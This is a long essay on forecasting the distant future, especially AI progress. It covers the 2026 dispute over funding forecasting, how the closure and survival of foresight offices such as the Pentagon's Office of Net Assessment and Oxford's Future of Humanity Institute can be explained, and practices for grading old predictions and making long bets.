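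Employees of AI companies could soon become a large new source of money. *Closing the LTFF* mentions that funders are interested in how to give away billions of dollars of it. Gooen thought this money might help groups like QURI but had not seen that happen by June 2026. Such donors could make forecasters less dependent on Good Ventures, but many would have a financial interest in the companies whose progress the forecasters are trying to predict.

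### The 2026 dispute

In *Forecasting is Way Overrated and We Should Stop Funding It*, Marcus Abramovitch (2026) argues that forecasting has been a poor use of charitable money. He estimates that donors connected with effective altruism have spent nearly $100 million on it. Other causes they support have produced results such as hens out of cages and lives saved from malaria, but he sees no comparable list of decisions that forecasts improved. He argues this even though he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful, since he was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and has made money on Polymarket.

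Abramovitch also argues that if forecasts were valuable, he would expect most of the money to go to teams answering important questions, but he sees most of it going to platforms and tools. He thinks the work survives partly because it is fun. Forecasting lets people compete and be right when others are wrong, and he compares it to a board game whose players believe they are improving the world. He accepts that it made sense to try a few grants in the hope of a very large payoff, but thinks donors who bet this way have to stop when the payoff doesn't come.

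The $100 million is a rough figure. The grants to FRI and Metaculus listed on Open Philanthropy's public grant pages total about $30 million, and his total also includes investments in companies such as Manifold. Estimates of current spending range from $10 million to $25 million a year, partly because people disagree about whether to count work such as *AI 2027*. Only some of this money goes to forecasts ten or more years ahead, so even if the funded work completely failed to improve decisions, that would be weak evidence about long-range work in particular.

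Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, wrote the fullest reply, *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated and We Should Stop* (Rosenberg, 2026). He opens by disclosing his position, and Abramovitch answers that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume they overrate it. The warning is fair, but it doesn't show which of Rosenberg's claims are wrong.

Rosenberg says FRI has influenced AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, and has advised senior US national security officials. Most of the details are confidential. FRI has shown its funders the case studies and asked them to judge the value. Abramovitch offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and said he might change his mind if he saw the case studies.

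One public example comes from the persuasion tournament, whose forecasters expected AI to max out most existing benchmarks within a few years and thought that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle arguments about AI's effects. Rosenberg reports that these findings helped inspire Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and Open Philanthropy's announcement cites the tournament. This is good evidence that a forecast can change a decision. But Open Philanthropy was also FRI's main donor, so the example doesn't show much demand for forecasts from anyone else.

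Rosenberg thinks FRI should be compared with think tanks and organisations that publish data, such as Our World in Data and Epoch AI. Their benefits are also spread thinly over many readers. He notes that the International AI Safety Report and major newspapers have cited FRI's work, and argues that a small fraction of the billions of dollars going into AI policy could reasonably be spent on finding out whose expectations are accurate. Abramovitch replies that even diffuse benefits can be estimated. He wants FRI to estimate how much each decision it influenced was worth and how much more likely FRI made it.

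The comparison with think tanks is fair, but it doesn't set a high standard, since Rosenberg himself is disappointed by most attempts to measure what think tanks achieve. He also concedes that typical experts and superforecasters have predicted AI progress poorly, and that he doesn't know whether forecasting research will do enough good.

Another participant objected that almost nothing would remain of Rosenberg's defence without its arguments about AI. On this view, FRI is an AI safety organisation and has to compete with other AI safety work for money. Rosenberg largely accepts this, because most of FRI's funding has gone to AI projects or to automating forecasting research. Coefficient Giving's decision to move forecasting grants into its AI fund creates roughly this competition. The decision doesn't clearly support either side, because Coefficient Giving closed the dedicated fund but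 kept the key grants.

Others defended forecasting on different grounds. The organiser of a yearly survey on AI progress, commenting on Abramovitch's post, said the survey was meant to show whether AI is moving faster than people expected and who predicts it well, not to guide important decisions directly. The organiser spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition, and even so the decision to run it was borderline. Someone else pointed out that inventions such as the steam engine failed for long periods before they became useful, though many failed inventions never became useful.

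Abramovitch also expected the predictions in *AI 2027* to fail, even if given twice as long, and to damage its supporters' credibility. He singled out the claim that by June 2027 most people at the leading AI company would have nothing useful to contribute. That criticism looks weaker now that the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to make human researchers unnecessary in 2027.

### Evidence of use for a forecast due in 2040

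Nobody can yet check whether a forecast for 2040 is accurate, but it is possible to check whether it changed a decision. Suppose a donor has to choose between two projects. One delivers one unit of benefit in five years. The other delivers two units in 2041, but will be worthless if AGI arrives by 2040. If the chance of AGI by then is *p*, the slower project has an expected benefit of

2 × (1 − *p*)

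The donor should choose the slower project if *p* is below 50%. A forecast that raises the donor's estimate of *p* from 30% to 40% does not change this choice, but one that raises it from 40% to 60% does.

An evaluator could ask the donor to write down an estimate and a choice before and after reading the forecast. With enough decisions, researchers could show forecasts to a random half of the decision-makers and compare the two groups. One participant in the dispute was already working on a randomised trial, and also suggested pooling confidential cases to roughly estimate their value.

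That participant could think of organisations interested in forecasts that together spend more than $100 billion a year, but expected most of them to do nothing substantial with the forecasts. If forecasts informed 1% of that spending and made it 1% more effective, the gain would be $10 million a year. Abramovitch distrusts estimates that multiply a small percentage by a huge number. The participant replied that an organisation can trace which parts of its budget used a forecast, so nobody has to guess the share of spending that forecasts inform. The gain in effectiveness is much harder to measure.

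Even a randomised trial would show only that forecasts influence people. In the example, a forecaster who persuades the donor to move from 40% to 60% gets credit now, even if 40% was the better estimate. Funders who reward influence alone will encourage confident and dramatic forecasts. They could reduce this risk by also scoring the forecaster's shorter-range predictions on the same subject, although accuracy on those is only weak evidence that the forecast for 2040 is sound.

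People who work with governments often complain that forecasters pay too little attention to decisions. A former adviser at the UK Treasury argues in *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* that the field is failing because it ignores how the world works. Sylvain Chevalier of Metaculus agrees that forecasts should improve important decisions, but writes that no one knows how best to do this.

Judging forecasts by the decisions they affect doesn't have to shorten their horizon. People make decisions today whose value depends on what the world is like in 2040, such as choosing careers, building power stations and setting safety policies. The test can also weed out distant questions that nobody needs answered. For example, a donor probably shouldn't pay much to find out whether brain emulation will arrive in 2060 or 2073 if no one would act differently based on the answer.

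Judging forecasting work by the decisions it changes shortens the horizon when those decisions have to come before the grant ends. A funder who checked AI Impacts' 2016 survey two years later might have found few decisions it had changed. The survey became much more useful in 2023, when researchers' expected dates for advanced AI moved much earlier. Without the earlier rounds, nobody would have known how sudden that change was or been able to collect the missing answers afterward. Surveys like this are cheap, so funders could exempt a few long-running ones from showing quick results and still apply the test to more expensive work.

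## Homes inside governments and universities

A group on a government or university payroll doesn't have to win a new grant every few years, but a minister, a legislature or a faculty can close it even if it still has money. Six long-range units give some idea of what helps a group last. Four of them closed between 1995 and 2025, although one has since come back in a smaller form.

### The Office of Net Assessment

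The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment opened in 1973 to compare American military strength with the Soviet Union's and to spot trends that might change the balance over the next 20 to 30 years. It later focused on China. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, puts the office's staff at about a dozen and its cost at $10–20 million a year. Senator Chuck Grassley (2020), its most persistent critic, gives an average of about $17 million a year for 2007 to 2019, or roughly one dollar in every 50,000 of the Pentagon's recent annual budget.

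The founding director, Andrew Marshall, ran the office for 41 years and told the staff to distrust conventional wisdom. Analysts sent their findings straight to the defence secretary and a few other senior leaders, so nobody lower down could block or soften them. Some studies had only one or two readers. The analysts could therefore report unwelcome conclusions, but few people elsewhere in the Pentagon had much reason to defend an office whose work they never saw.

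Having one main reader also made the office depend on one official. Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s. Ashton Carter, secretary when Jim Baker succeeded Marshall in 2015, wanted assessments of near-term threats as well, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*. Seventeen secretaries have taken over since the one who founded the office, counting Rumsfeld's two terms separately. If each had a 5% chance of closing it, the chance that one of them would do so is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58%.

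The Pentagon considered closing the office in 2013, under Chuck Hagel. House members from both parties wrote to Hagel that this would be a serious error, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The office survived, but its 2014 budget was only about $9 million. Its supporters then tried to protect it by law. A bill to make it an independent organisation died in the Senate (BillTrack50, *US S1906*, 2014). But the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2015* (2014) included a section on the office, a month before Marshall retired.

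Grassley's campaign against the office began over its contracts with one outside professor. The Pentagon's inspector general audited the contracts and, by Grassley's (2019) account, found significant flaws in how the office managed and oversaw them. In February 2025 Grassley (2025) sent a longer list of complaints to the new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. The office had paid for a paper that traced American belligerence to Scotch-Irish culture, and for another that dealt largely with Vladimir Putin's neurological development. When Grassley asked what else it had bought, the office sent a list of contracts and classified the entire list.

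Grassley also complained that the office had stopped doing net assessments, the comparisons it existed to make, but his evidence is mixed. Grassley (2022) says in *Office of Net Assessment* that the director admitted in 2018 that the office had produced none since 2007, but also quotes an inspector general's report that it does produce highly classified ones. Two odd papers prove little about an office that commissioned a great many studies. Secrecy did more damage than those papers, because the office couldn't show a sceptical senator what the money had bought.

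On 13 March 2025 Hegseth ordered officials to reassign the staff, end the office's contracts and, within 30 days, produce a plan to rebuild it in line with his priorities. The Pentagon cited efficiency, accountability and a focus on "the most pressing national security challenges". A spokesman promised that the department would still meet its statutory requirements (full statement reprinted in Small Wars Journal, 2025).

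The office cost so little that efficiency is a weak explanation for closing it. In *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (RSIS, Singapore, 2025), Yang Zi suspects that politics played at least some part. The day after the order, a Pentagon social media account accused the office of involvement in the "Russian collusion hoax", the administration's name for the claim that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign had worked with Russia. Others had for years made a more substantial criticism, that the office studied distant threats while the Pentagon was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan.

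The office's defenders reply that nobody else in the Pentagon was likely to do that work. In CNAS's *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked in the office, credits it with recognising China as a future military rival in the 1990s, when most of Washington expected China to become a cooperative partner. If so, the office was right about something important decades early, but it also ran thousands of war games and kept much of its work classified, so outsiders can't count the warnings that proved wrong. Its record has the same gap as that of the 1960s forecasters, even though its staff had fifty years to check their own work.

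Wikipedia's *Office of Net Assessment* reports that Hegseth restored the office with a smaller budget. It cites a *Washington Post* article of 24 October 2025 whose headline adds that he downgraded the office. In August 2026 the Department of Defense (2026) still listed the director's post among positions it had abolished or reduced in rank, and named no director after Baker. Whoever runs the office now probably lacks the standing Marshall had as a principal adviser to the secretary.

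The 2014 law may have helped bring the office back, though no official has said so. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, which Congress also requires, lost staff in May 2025 but stayed open, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). In both cases, a secretary who wanted less of the work could shrink the office without asking Congress to change the law.

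### *Global Trends* and the Strategic Futures Group

The US intelligence community's Strategic Futures Group wrote for a much wider audience. Its main product was *Global Trends*, a public report that has appeared every four or five years since 1997 and looks 15 to 20 years ahead. The 2017 edition included a scenario in which a pandemic in 2023 sharply reduced travel. COVID-19 did this in 2020, so the scenario was a useful warning, though *Global Trends* gave it no probability.

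On 20 August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganisation that would cut her office by over 40% and save more than $700 million a year, according to the news release (ODNI, 2025). Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* reported that the staff had already fallen from nearly 2,000 to about 1,500 and would fall to about 1,300. Gabbard eliminated the Strategic Futures Group but kept parts of several other units by merging them into the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates long-range analysis.

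In ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, Gabbard's office accused the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda. Her team had reviewed the draft 2025 report and concluded that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote views that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

These are two separate charges. Breaking analytic standards would be a good reason to reject a draft, but the fact sheet gives no example that a reader could check. Disagreeing with the president's priorities isn't an analytic fault. The intelligence community's own standards require analysts to be independent of political considerations, and a forecast that always agreed with current policy would be of little use to anyone planning for 2045. The fact sheet lists expected savings for four other units but none for this one, so saving money was probably a minor consideration.

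Paul Pillar, a retired CIA officer, calls the accusations nonsensical in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, published in The National Interest. He argues that the reports are more detached from current policy arguments than almost anything else the intelligence agencies produce, partly because they look so far ahead and partly because they identify possible problems without recommending solutions.

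This is a good description of what the format was meant to achieve, but the detachment didn't protect the group. Forecasting 2045 requires taking positions on migration, climate, alliances and other issues that politicians are arguing about now. The timing added to the risk. Most editions came out between a presidential election and the inauguration, under the president who had been in office while analysts were writing them. The 2025 edition was still unpublished when Trump returned to office, so the new administration, which would have been its most important reader, had the power to cancel it.

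Gabbard has since left. The footnotes to *Estimating the estimators* record that by early August 2026, less than a year after the announcement, her job had passed to an interim head and then to Jay Clayton. At that rate, an office that plans twenty years ahead can easily work under ten directors, any of whom can close it.

The reorganisation also affected short-range forecasters. Gabbard told IARPA to invest in near-term problems instead of "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant". IARPA had funded the tournaments in which the first superforecasters emerged. Those tournaments used short-range questions, but research on how to forecast was a long-term bet.

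### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment through the Technology Assessment Act of 1972 to tell its members what new technologies might do before they had to legislate on them. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its board. Congressional committees requested most of its studies. For each one, staff assembled a panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the subject, spent a year or two on the research, and set out policy options without choosing between them. The office published about 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to genetic engineering.

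By 1995 the US Office of Technology Assessment had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of some $22 million, around 1% of what Congress spent on itself. Republicans had just won both chambers after promising to shrink government, and they wanted to begin with Congress. Critics said the office's studies often arrived too late to affect a bill and duplicated what other agencies or universities could provide. Some conservatives also resented its sceptical reports on Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, led an attempt to save the office, but Congress ended its funding and it closed that September.

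Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so the office still exists in law, but it has no staff or budget. In 2019, House appropriators proposed $6 million to restart it, but the final budget left the money out.

Nothing replaced the Office of Technology Assessment for several years after Congress defunded it in 1995. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, began producing a few technology assessments, and in 2019 it set up a permanent science and technology team. This team is harder to close than its predecessor, because members of Congress who dislike one of its reports would have to confront an agency of about 3,000 people whose head serves a single 15-year term. But the team has to compete for attention inside an agency whose main job is to audit current spending.

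The complaint about lateness has some merit, since a committee that has to vote in March gets little help from a study due in November. But to work faster, the office would have had to do less of what made it different from a committee's own staff. Critics of net assessment at the Pentagon made a similar complaint about Iraq and Afghanistan. A long-range unit is always open to this criticism, because someone with an urgent problem can point out that the unit is working on something else.

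### Finland's committee and Singapore's centre

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993, during a severe recession, as a temporary body to respond to a government report on the country's long-term prospects. It became permanent in 2000, when Finland adopted a new constitution. The constitution names only a few committees and leaves the rest to parliament's rules of procedure, which list the Committee for the Future alongside ordinary committees such as transport and agriculture.

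The committee consists of 17 members of parliament from both government and opposition parties. Once in each four-year term, the government submits a report on the future, and the committee prepares parliament's reply. Its counterpart in the government is the prime minister, so a specific person has to take part in the exchange. The committee has a small secretariat and commissions outside research. It has lasted through eight general elections and prime ministers from several parties.

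Some of the committee's work is close to technology forecasting. In 2013 Risto Linturi, Osmo Kuusi and Toni Ahlqvist drew up a list for it of 100 technologies that could transform society, and Linturi and Kuusi produced a revised list in 2018. Most of the forecasters in Muehlhauser's review never returned to their subject in this way. The lists, however, rank technologies by promise and importance instead of giving probabilities and dates.

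Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures has no comparable legal basis. The civil service set it up in 2009, building on scenario planning that the defence ministry had begun in the 1980s. Since 2015 it has belonged to the Strategy Group in the Prime Minister's Office, which coordinates policy across ministries. The centre helps prepare national scenarios every few years, looks for emerging issues, and trains officials elsewhere in the government in the same methods. Its readers write the ministries' plans, and many have learned its techniques.

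The centre has continued since its main patron, Peter Ho, retired as head of the civil service in 2010. But it has never faced a transfer of power between parties, which is what ended the American units; Gabbard, for example, inherited *Global Trends* from political opponents. The same party has governed Singapore since 1959, and the change of prime minister in 2024 was a planned succession within it.

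Neither body has published a record that would show whether it forecasts well. Both could also have survived partly by avoiding conclusions that would anger the people who can close them. There is no direct evidence of this, but the risk is greater for groups close to power. Marshall's rule that his office was there "to inform, not to please" is harder to follow when the analysts' readers are also their managers.

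### The Future of Humanity Institute

Universities seem better suited to work that takes decades, because they are old, they value independence, and their leaders don't change with elections. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it became one of the best-known centres for research on advanced AI and human extinction. Stuart Armstrong worked there when he and Sotala compared 95 AI predictions, and several of its researchers helped Katja Grace with the 2016 survey of AI researchers.

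The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, although it employed mathematicians, computer scientists and others who had little to do with a philosophy department. According to the institute's closing statement, the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring starting in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

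Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, wrote its final report (2024). Sandberg describes an institute that wanted to move quickly and a faculty with rigid rules and slow decisions. After a funder and the university both approved one small grant, getting the money into the institute's account took 308 emails. Sandberg also accepts some of the blame, writing that the institute put too little work into university politics and its relationship with the faculty.

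Oxford's explanation was much shorter. The university said that it regularly considers how best to structure its research, and that this had led it to close the institute. It praised the institute's contribution and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue in the field. It did not publicly answer Sandberg's account point by point, so most of the detail comes from one side. Some people have linked the closure to an old racist email for which Bostrom apologised in January 2023, but that can't explain a hiring freeze that began in 2020.

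A shortage of money can't explain it either. Donors had given the institute millions of pounds, and the freeze prevented it from asking for more. Outside grants may even have weakened its position. They made the institute less dependent on the faculty for money, but the faculty still had to handle its contracts, recruitment and offices, and had little to gain. A department that relied on the institute for teaching would have had a stronger reason to keep it.

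The Centre for the Governance of AI began inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became an independent non-profit in 2021, three years before the institute closed. Leaving a university gives a group control over hiring but makes it dependent on donors again. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence avoids much of this trade-off because it has an endowment and no large permanent staff for a department to manage.

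### What the lasting units share

| Unit | Formal basis | Main readers | Who can end it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Net Assessment | Pentagon directive, then a section in a 2014 act | Defence secretary | Defence secretary, in practice | Closed after 51 years, then restored at a lower rank |
| Strategic Futures Group | Part of the intelligence director's office | New administrations and the public | Director of National Intelligence | Cut after 28 years of *Global Trends* |
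| Office of Technology Assessment | Act of 1972 | Congressional committees | Congress, by withholding money | Closed after 23 years |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Unit of a university faculty | Researchers, donors and policymakers | The faculty and university | Closed after 19 years |
| Committee for the Future | Parliament's rules of procedure | Members of parliament | Parliament | Running since 1993 |
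| Centre for Strategic Futures | Unit of the Prime Minister's Office | Senior civil servants | Prime minister | Running since 2009 |

A founding law is neither necessary nor sufficient for an office to survive. Singapore's centre has lasted without one, and the Office of Technology Assessment closed with its act still in force. An act can make closure slower or more embarrassing, but legislators still have to approve the office's funding each year. Being small and cheap didn't save the Office of Net Assessment or the Strategic Futures Group, and may have made them easier to close, since few voters or contractors would notice.

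The founders mattered less than their reputations suggest. Marshall's office lasted ten years after he retired, and Singapore's centre has continued for sixteen years since Ho retired. The institute at Oxford closed while Bostrom was still leading it.

Two protections recur in the bodies that have lasted. The people who could close these bodies also use the work or take part in it, and the work feeds into a scheduled official process. Finnish members of parliament sit on the committee and have to answer a government report every term. Singapore's national scenarios go to officials who are about to write plans. Japan's technology surveys, which feed a new science plan every five years, also have both protections.

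Either protection can fail without the other. Members of Congress sat on the board of the Office of Technology Assessment, but no regular congressional procedure depended on its studies. *Global Trends* came out on a schedule, but planners could proceed without it. It seems reasonable to guess that a unit needs both, though this guess was formed after seeing how these few cases turned out, so they can't also be used to test it.

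Chance alone could produce a pattern this neat. Suppose exactly two of the six units share a feature that has no effect on survival. The probability that they are the two that never closed is 1 in 15. Someone who examines five unrelated features of this kind, such as legal basis, patron, size, distance from current policy and audience, has a 29% chance (1 − (14/15)⁵) of finding at least one perfect match by luck.

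The countries also differ politically in ways that could fully explain why some units closed and others survived. Three of the four closed units belonged to the US federal government, where power passes between two parties that increasingly distrust each other's appointees. A committee like Finland's might not last two elections there. Finland is usually governed by broad coalitions, and Singapore by one party.

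The lessons also depend on when the comparison is made. In 2024 the Office of Net Assessment would have been the most successful example on this list, and someone drawing lessons from it might have recommended a secretive office that writes for one powerful reader and keeps the same director for forty years. Hegseth has since closed the office, and neither Finland's committee nor Singapore's centre has yet lasted as long as it did.

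Better evidence would require a list of foresight offices that includes the obscure failures. Many governments have opened such offices since the 1990s, and some closed within a few years without a single article written about them. A researcher could record how each office was set up, who read its work and which changes of government it went through, then see which features were more common among the offices that survived. This information is mostly in old budgets and organisation charts, and it gets harder to find as closed offices' websites disappear.

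## Working habits that protect long-range questions

After a foresight office closes, its forecasts stay useful only if people who never worked there can find, understand and check them. That depends largely on habits that take little effort and need no minister's approval, such as writing down criteria and reviewing old predictions. Outsiders can see whether a group has these habits, but it is harder to tell how much they help.

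### Writing for a stranger

In 1995 the writer Kevin Kelly bet $1,000 against the author Kirk Sale, who expected civilisation to collapse by 2020. Kelly worded the bet on the spot during an interview, saying that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to a convergence of global currency collapse, significant warfare between rich and poor, and sizeable environmental disasters.

*Concluding our 25-year Bet* (Kelly, 2021) reprints the verdict of William Patrick, the book editor who judged the bet. Sale had predicted that the dollar, the yen and the mark would be worthless, so Patrick easily gave the economic part to Kelly. He gave the environment to Sale and called war a toss-up, with an edge to Sale. Kelly won only because Sale needed all three. Kelly now thinks "close" was a poor word to use in the bet, because it is completely arbitrary.

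On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He gave each one a year before which it would not happen, a year by which it would, or the label "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. He promised to review them every January until 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) is the eighth review. He has never changed the original wording and adds his comments in a separate column.

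His newer predictions are less precise. For example, he predicts that the dexterity of humanoid robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Someone else grading this in 2036 would first have to decide what counts as pathetic.

In stories about the future, it can be hard to tell when events are supposed to happen. A reader of *AI 2027* had to ask the AI Futures Project when two of its fictional AI systems were supposed to come out, because the website and a widely shared graph seemed to give different dates. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows a simple way to attach probabilities to forecasts. For each of five kinds of task, it names an easier feat with about an 80% chance of happening that year and a harder one with about a 20% chance.

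Forecasters also need to save copies of their sources. The Long Now Foundation's *A Long Bet on Link Rot Is Resolved* (2022) cites a study of links to specific web pages in *New York Times* articles from 1998 to 2019. A quarter no longer worked, and in a smaller sample of working links, an eighth led to pages that had changed significantly. If that sample was typical, about a third of the links had failed one way or the other (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.125 = 0.34). The evidence for precise wording comes from comparisons, such as how easily Patrick could judge the different parts of one bet, rather than from measurements like these.

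### Going back to grade

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about how AI would develop year by year from 2022 to 2026. An outside reader graded the first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). Kokotajlo then reviewed the whole essay with an interviewer, Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table shows some of the verdicts. A dash means the outside reader didn't discuss the claim individually.

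| Claim | Outside grader | Kokotajlo and Collier |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: AI revenue covers training costs within about a year | Right, and impressive | Right |
| 2024: no substantially bigger models | Right, and impressive | Partly wrong, since companies trained some |
| 2024: new factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2024: the US and China fight over chips | – | Right, but it began in 2022 |
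| 2024–26: AI propaganda and censorship split the internet by ideology | – | Mostly wrong |
| 2025: AI agents browse the web and use computers | – | Right |
| 2025: developers train these agents on games such as *Diplomacy* | – | Wrong |
| 2026: AI assistants finally arrive | – | Right |

The outside grader judged 19 of 35 claims right, nine ambiguous or partly right, and seven wrong. The share judged fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. The write-up's total row contains addition errors, and the reader who pointed them out also gave an incorrect grand total.

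The grader spent about an hour on the exercise, or less than two minutes a claim, and relied mostly on intuition. They changed several scores after showing a draft to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, so the grading wasn't fully independent.

To avoid rewarding easy predictions, the grader rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). But it is hard to judge in 2025 how surprising a claim would have seemed in 2021. When a reader, Thane (2025), asked about this, Kokotajlo recalled that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had then thought the essay "about right". He may have written down what a small circle of insiders already expected, which would still be useful to everyone else but would be weaker evidence of his own skill. The essay also covered at most five years, so it is weak evidence about forecasts for 2040.

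Kokotajlo's own review explained the misses better. He had assumed that developers would teach AI assistants to play video games because they already knew how to build AI that could play them. He told Collier that he had overlooked how much it costs to process video with a language model and how little revenue the feature would earn. An outsider could have marked the claim wrong but could not have found the mistake in his reasoning.

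Forecasters who grade themselves also decide how charitably to read their own words. Kokotajlo had predicted that a religious coalition would build a separate internet. In 2025 he admitted this hadn't happened, but suggested that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Donald Trump's launch of Truth Social might mean things were "basically on track". By 2026, pressed by an interviewer, he called the prediction a failure. He still thought AI propaganda might be as widespread as he had feared without anyone noticing, a claim that is hard to check.

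The inventor Ray Kurzweil is a more extreme case. Of 108 predictions from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he rated 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", a total of 94%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. *Assessing Kurzweil*, for which nine volunteers graded the same book as 172 statements, calls him an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". In *Futurist predictions*, Luu puts his accuracy at 7%. A success rate means little unless the grader also publishes the list of claims and the rules for judging them.

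The State of AI Report publishes its list of predictions in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). Its team makes about ten predictions each year and grades them a year later, giving a short reason for each verdict. Of the 69 graded since 2018, the team counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

The reasons show that some of the grading was generous. One hit required a model to match a record of 90.88% on an image test with a tenth of the parameters, but the model the team cites scored 89.53% with about a fifth. Another predicted that a company would buy a chip maker, and the team broadened the wording to buying or building one. A third predicted a top-ten song made with AI, but the evidence was an older song and one that reached number 27 in Germany. Counting these three as misses lowers the hit rate from 48% to 43%.

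There is little evidence that grading has made the team more accurate. With half credit for partial hits, the team scored 44% on its 2018 predictions, between 50% and 75% on the next six sets, and 45% on those from 2025. The predictions may have become harder, but nobody can tell because they had no probabilities attached. The State of AI Report (2026) warns against comparing its results with a coin flip, because most predictions concern unusual events.

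Each year, Taylor grades other people's forecasts, including casual remarks. In *2025 in AI predictions*, only one of the 12 predictions about 2025 was correct, and another was partly correct. Most of the rest overestimated AI progress. Taylor notes that this is a convenience sample and that people who make bold short-term predictions tend to be optimists, so the poor result doesn't contradict the good result for Kokotajlo's essay.

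Marking a forecast only as "false" can also hide how close it came, and an error of a few months hardly matters to someone planning ten years ahead. One person expected a freely downloadable model about as good as OpenAI's o3 by the third quarter of 2025. Taylor marks this as false but close, because the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar scores in the fourth quarter.

### Bets that outlast the argument

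The bet between Kelly and Sale inspired Long Bets, a website where people bet on the distant future, according to Business Insider. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, runs the site. Anyone can publish a prediction there for $50 under their real name. The rules require the prediction to look at least two years ahead and to come with a written argument for why the subject matters and why the prediction will come true.

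A challenger has to write a counterargument, and each side then stakes at least $200 at even odds. The foundation invests the money, keeps half of any growth to run the site, and gives the rest to the winner's chosen charity. The foundation decides who won unless both people are alive and agree. It can also choose a similar charity if the original no longer exists and the winner has died.

On 22 February 2011, the web developer Jeremy Keith predicted that the web address of his prediction would stop working within eleven years. The next year, MetaFilter founder Matthew Haughey bet against him, and each staked $500. In his argument, reprinted in the Internet Archive's *A Long Bet Pays Off* (2022), Keith wrote that he "would love to be proven wrong". The address still worked in 2022, so the money went to the Internet Archive, which Haughey had chosen.

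Both men doubted that the result showed much about the web. Haughey pointed out that they had really bet on whether Long Bets would survive. In *On a long bet* he rereads his argument and calls it "hilariously short-sighted" because he had written mostly about stable technology and ignored how many businesses and small sites disappear. He won the bet but no longer accepts his reasoning, and he could see its flaws only because the site had kept it.

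Few people use the Long Bets site. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern counted 29 bets in the site's first 15 years, nine of them finished, and about 207 open predictions. Among predictions whose dates had passed, false ones outnumbered true ones by more than three to one.

Gwern blames the even odds, poor upkeep and the cost of tying up money. If the fund earns 3% a year and the stock market 7%, a bettor with a chance *p* of winning gets more money to charity by betting for *t* years only if

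2 × *p* × 1.03<sup>*t*</sup> > 1.07<sup>*t*</sup>

To raise as much for charity as investing the money and donating it later, a bettor needs a 54% chance of winning over two years and 73% over ten. After about 18 years, even a certain winner would do better to invest. In the discussion of Gwern's *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, the programmer who wrote the Long Bets site's original software replied that people make long bets to state a disagreement clearly and be accountable for it, not to raise money.

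The defence is fair, but the evidence for it is mostly testimony from people like Haughey. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* describes another public bet, in which one bettor wrote before the deadline that he would probably lose because he had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Nobody has shown that people who bet learn more from their mistakes than people who only publish forecasts.

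### Questions that sound foolish

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference and found that most conversations were about the dangers of AI. He warned in Vox that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from helping poor people and animals. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews retracts that warning and describes the reasoning that misled him.

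He had assumed that if AI were going to be so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now thinks they were worse at prediction than he had believed, or had less reason to try. He also distrusted any argument that needed many leaps of imagination.

The people he met included Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who shapes the personality of Anthropic's Claude models; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded Redwood Research. Askell and Shlegeris were not yet working full-time on AI safety in 2015, but they belonged to a group where people could take the subject seriously before committing their careers to it.

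Matthews's account is personal testimony, and he isn't neutral, since he now works for Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work. He also names people who turned out to be right. Someone who had met three believers in a technology that failed would have had no reason to write such an article.

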